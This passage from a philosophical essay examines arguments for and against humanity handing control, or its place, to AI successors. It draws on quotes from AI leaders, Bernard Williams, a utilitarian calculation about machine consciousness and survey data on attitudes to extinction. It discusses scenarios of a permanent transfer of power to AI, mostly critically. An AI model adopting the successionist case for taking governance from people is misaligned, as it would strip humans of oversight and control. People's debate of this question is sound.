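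Heads of AI companies mostly disown the idea of a handover in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2017 that people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could find a way to merge with it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* cites this alongside his later statement that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". In November 2026 Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that handing governance to AI was a bad idea. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he said the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

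Many people expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture that he adapted for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in late 2026. On this view, firms that keep humans in charge will lose to firms that don't, and governments will follow, until people live very comfortably but can't control where society is heading. Ball says he despises this view and that it persists because hardly anyone can describe a convincing alternative. In arguing against it, he admits he can't rely on the claim that AI lacks "genuine understanding", since AI systems are already making progress on problems that people had failed to solve for centuries.

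Ball instead bases humanity's claim on its past. Humans created morality, law and music, and he thinks this civilisation belongs to them. This doesn't clearly exclude machines, and he concedes that systems that have read almost everything people wrote are in some sense heirs too. The researcher at the symposium used the same inheritance to justify our departure, but machines could become heirs without humans having to leave. Ball's other argument seems better to me. A citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, so it is hard to see why she should lose it to a machine with better judgement.

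### Loyalty to one's own kind

Shiller suspects that people reject his conclusion because they are biased towards their own species, as people have been towards their own sex or race. Google co-founder Larry Page made a similar accusation in 2015 when he called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for resisting the idea that digital minds should take over.

Bernard Williams answered this kind of charge in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought the universe had no point of view, so human beings could be neither important nor unimportant to it. He argued that our values are human values, and that we can't step outside them to ask whether humanity deserves our support. He also denied that preferring human beings is like racism. Racists feel obliged to offer reasons for their preference, and the reasons are false, whereas "she's a human being" can be a reason to help somebody without further theory.

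Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who arrive on Earth, study us fairly and conclude that the world would go better if they took charge of us or even got rid of us. Some humans might find their arguments convincing and want to help. Williams thought the right question to ask those people was which side they were on.

Williams's example makes Shiller's conclusion look much less like simple decency, and it explains why the contented islanders may stay where they are. But Williams knew that loyalty to one's own group has often served as an excuse for cruelty. Loyalty can justify our staying, but it doesn't justify everything we might do to stay. If conscious machines existed and one asked us to stop hurting it, "which side are you on?" would be a poor answer.

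The test case isn't clearly wrong on grounds of loyalty either. Nobody in variant B sides with an invader against other humans. The last people are good to one another and don't want children. In variant A, where people live on in comfort without influence, a loyal first generation might even choose the handover to make its descendants comfortable. Vox's article replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us. This works well against Faggella's cosmic questions, but it makes variant B harder to criticise, because the people there no longer value having successors.

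Each side tries to explain away the other's beliefs. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, so ideas that present our replacement as heroic or inevitable spread because they relieve the pain. That may well be true of some successionists, just as attachment to our own species may explain some of the hostility to Shiller, but neither explanation shows whether his fifth premise is correct.

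### A path people chose knowingly

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that there could be good reasons to share power with AI systems, but thinks humanity should choose to do so knowingly. This condition helps defenders of a handover, who would only have to show that people understood what they were giving up and decided to give it up.

The test case as it stands doesn't meet the condition, because people agree to each contract but never decide on the outcome. In variant C, they also gradually lose the judgement they would need to make a knowing choice.

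Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticizes companies for consulting the public about how their AI should behave but never about whether to build it. The more power a technology would take from people, the stronger their claim to a say beforehand. Companies could point out that no electorate voted for the steam engine either, but that claim was weaker then because nobody proposed to let steam engines govern.

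Even a fair vote on the whole outcome might not make a handover acceptable. If 60 per cent of people voted for a permanent handover, the other 40 per cent would lose their influence too. A majority can reasonably bind a minority for the few years until the next election, but after a permanent handover no later election would matter.

### Successors who might feel nothing

Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds were conscious. If they weren't, Faggella's flame would have gone out, and nobody would enjoy the resources humanity had left them.

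Doubt about whether machines would be conscious may not help the critic much against a total utilitarian. Suppose the resources that support 100 people at 68 points of well-being each could instead support 1,000 artificial minds, each at 90 points if conscious and zero if not. The human total is 6,800, and the machine total would be 90,000 if the machines were conscious. Even a 10 per cent chance of consciousness gives the machines an expected total of 9,000, which exceeds the human total. Someone who maximises expected well-being would therefore replace us despite a 90 per cent chance that the machines would feel nothing.

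The answer changes if people can wait, say because scientists will learn for certain within one generation whether such machines are conscious, and if humanity can't come back once it is gone.

| Policy | First generation | Second generation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace people | 6,800 | 6,800 | 13,600 |
| Replace people now | 9,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Wait, then decide | 6,800 | 15,120 | 21,920 |

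The figure of 15,120 is the expected total from a 10 per cent chance of 90,000 and a 90 per cent chance of 6,800. The second outcome is 6,800 because people who learned that the machines felt nothing would keep the Earth for themselves. Waiting loses 2,200 points in the first generation and gains 6,120 in the second, so even someone who accepts all of Shiller's values should wait if waiting would teach us something. If it wouldn't, delay only reduces well-being, and the utilitarian would have to gamble or stop judging by expected totals.

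Waiting is best here only because extinction is irreversible. If people could return after a failed replacement, replacing them now and correcting the mistake later would be better. Defenders of a peaceful handover therefore have their own good reason to prefer delegation that people can revoke, or at least to keep more than a token human population until they know what the machines are.

This argument has less force against variants A and C, where people remain to enjoy life even if the machines aren't conscious. The worry in those variants is that people might want their influence back and be unable to get it, which could happen whether or not the machines are conscious.

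### What people say when asked

The first claim gets much of its appeal from the feeling that extinction would be terrible even if nobody suffered. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how widely people share it. In their first study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. The same people were nearly neutral about whether the world is better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

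The main studies used a thought experiment by Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the difference between the second and third counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad", much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover.

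The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions. One version replaced people with zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The researchers reminded a third group to consider the long-term consequences, and told a fourth that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who thought the most important cause was reducing the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes.

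| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.*

The sterility version is closest to variant B, because nobody dies early. It doubled the share in Britain, which suggests that people pay more attention to the loss of the future when there are no deaths. The American increase was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. In both countries most people still thought the first 80 per cent mattered more. Their answers may reflect the grief of people who wanted children and couldn't have them, which variant B excludes.

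Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly whether extinction within a century would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, surveyed between 2022 and 2024, 66 to 70 per cent called it bad, 21 to 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad, and under 10 per cent called it good. Most participants had pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, but on average people still considered extinction bad when it involved none, and one of their most strongly endorsed reasons was the loss of all human progress.

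These results give the first claim some support in variant B, but less than the headline figures suggest. The participants weren't told that the last generation had freely chosen not to have children or that machines would preserve and continue human knowledge. If people mainly regret the loss of progress, the second detail could change their answers considerably. About a third of respondents didn't call extinction bad, so a defender of variant B isn't rejecting a view that everyone holds.

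There is even less evidence about a loss of influence. Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) describes a survey conducted with the Heartland Institute, an American think tank. Among likely voters aged 18 to 39, 41 per cent supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, while 49 per cent were opposed. Some supporters may just have been expressing their opinion of politicians, and they might have answered differently if asked about a permanent transfer. Still, a critic can hardly say it is common sense that variant A is wrong when two in five young voters say they would accept something like it.

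Even a unanimous survey wouldn't prove that a handover was wrong, since whole societies have shared moral mistakes. But philosophers on both sides appeal to their reactions to imagined cases, such as the Uffizi and Williams's aliens, so it matters whether other people share those reactions. A better survey would describe a voluntary, painless handover, vary whether people die out, lose influence or lose their judgement, and ask separately whether the outcome is bad and whether anybody did wrong. I expect variant C would draw the strongest objections, but this is a guess.
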